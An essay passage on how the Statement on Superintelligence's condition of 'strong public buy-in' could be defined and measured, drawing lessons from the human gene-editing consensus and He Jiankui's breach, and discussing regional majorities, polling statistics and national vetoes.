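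By 2015, CRISPR had made it much easier for biologists to edit the genes of a human embryo. Any change would pass to the child's descendants. That December, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a child this way until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions for developing superintelligence.

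The summit's organizers did not say whose consensus they meant or how anyone would recognize it. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies listed conditions under which trials might go ahead. It asked for continuing public participation, which is a weaker requirement than consensus because researchers can consult people who still disagree.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The 2015 statement had no force of law, and because he had worked largely in secret, colleagues had little chance to object. His breach affected three children and any descendants they have, but a single successful breach of a ban on superintelligence could affect everybody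 and might leave no court to punish it.

### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in". Somebody would have to define that phrase before a lab asked for permission to build, or the condition could fail as "broad societal consensus" did.

The vote has to include people everywhere, because the danger would cross borders. But a simple world majority would not be enough. Asia has nearly 60% of the world's people, so a proposal could pass on Asian votes alone. Switzerland protects its small cantons from a similar problem by requiring constitutional changes to win both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A comparable rule for superintelligence could require two-thirds support worldwide and a majority in each of about ten regions.

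Polls alone would be a poor way to measure that support. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that they give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals. The level of support also depends on how undecided people are counted. If 55% of people said yes, 25% said no and 20% didn't know, support would be 55% of everyone but 69% of those with an opinion, and only the higher figure would pass a two-thirds test. The lower figure is the right one, because people who have not made up their minds have not agreed to anything.

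A better approach would combine several of the methods above. A global assembly could hear the evidence and write the question. Each country could then vote on it or, if a vote was impossible, have people with no stake in the answer run a large survey. Voters would need to know which machine the builders proposed, what independent evaluators thought of it, and who would share the benefits. The survey should also ask what people would want if every other country stopped, because someone who says yes only out of fear of China has not agreed that the machine is worth the risk.

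Support would also have to last. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of its ten teams found opinions changing often, even from day to day. In one team's sessions, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy they chose. This is a good reason to ask people about chatbot rules again every year or so. But people can't take back their permission once a superintelligence exists, so repeated votes on whether to build one have to happen beforehand.

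If a single yes is enough, polling often makes a mistaken approval more likely. Suppose that only 48% of people favor building and that pollsters question a new random sample of 1,000 every month. Each poll has about a 10% chance of showing a majority in favor by luck, so the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 72%. Requiring majorities in two polls chosen in advance, a year apart, would reduce the chance of a mistaken approval to about 1%. There should be another vote if the design changed or if evaluators found a new danger, and permission should lapse if nobody renewed it.

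The most difficult case is a split between countries. Giving every country a veto would respect those that refused, but it would almost guarantee a permanent ban. Even if each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 20,000. If ten regions held the vetoes instead, with the same odds for each, the chance would be about 60%. People in a country that voted no could still be outvoted within their region. A regional veto would therefore reduce the number of people exposed to the danger against their will, but not to zero.

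In some countries, nobody could measure opinion reliably because citizens could not speak freely, and a government's approval is not the same as its people's. If China were one of these countries, supporters would need the backing of about 80% of everyone else to be sure that two-thirds of the world agreed. Enforcing a ban would still require the Chinese government's cooperation.

If the publics of the United States and China said yes and most others said no, the condition for lifting the ban would not be met. Both governments might still build superintelligent machines and say they had asked their own voters. The countries that had refused could withhold chips, equipment or trade. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold, so they would depend on the two governments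 having promised in advance to accept even an unwelcome result.
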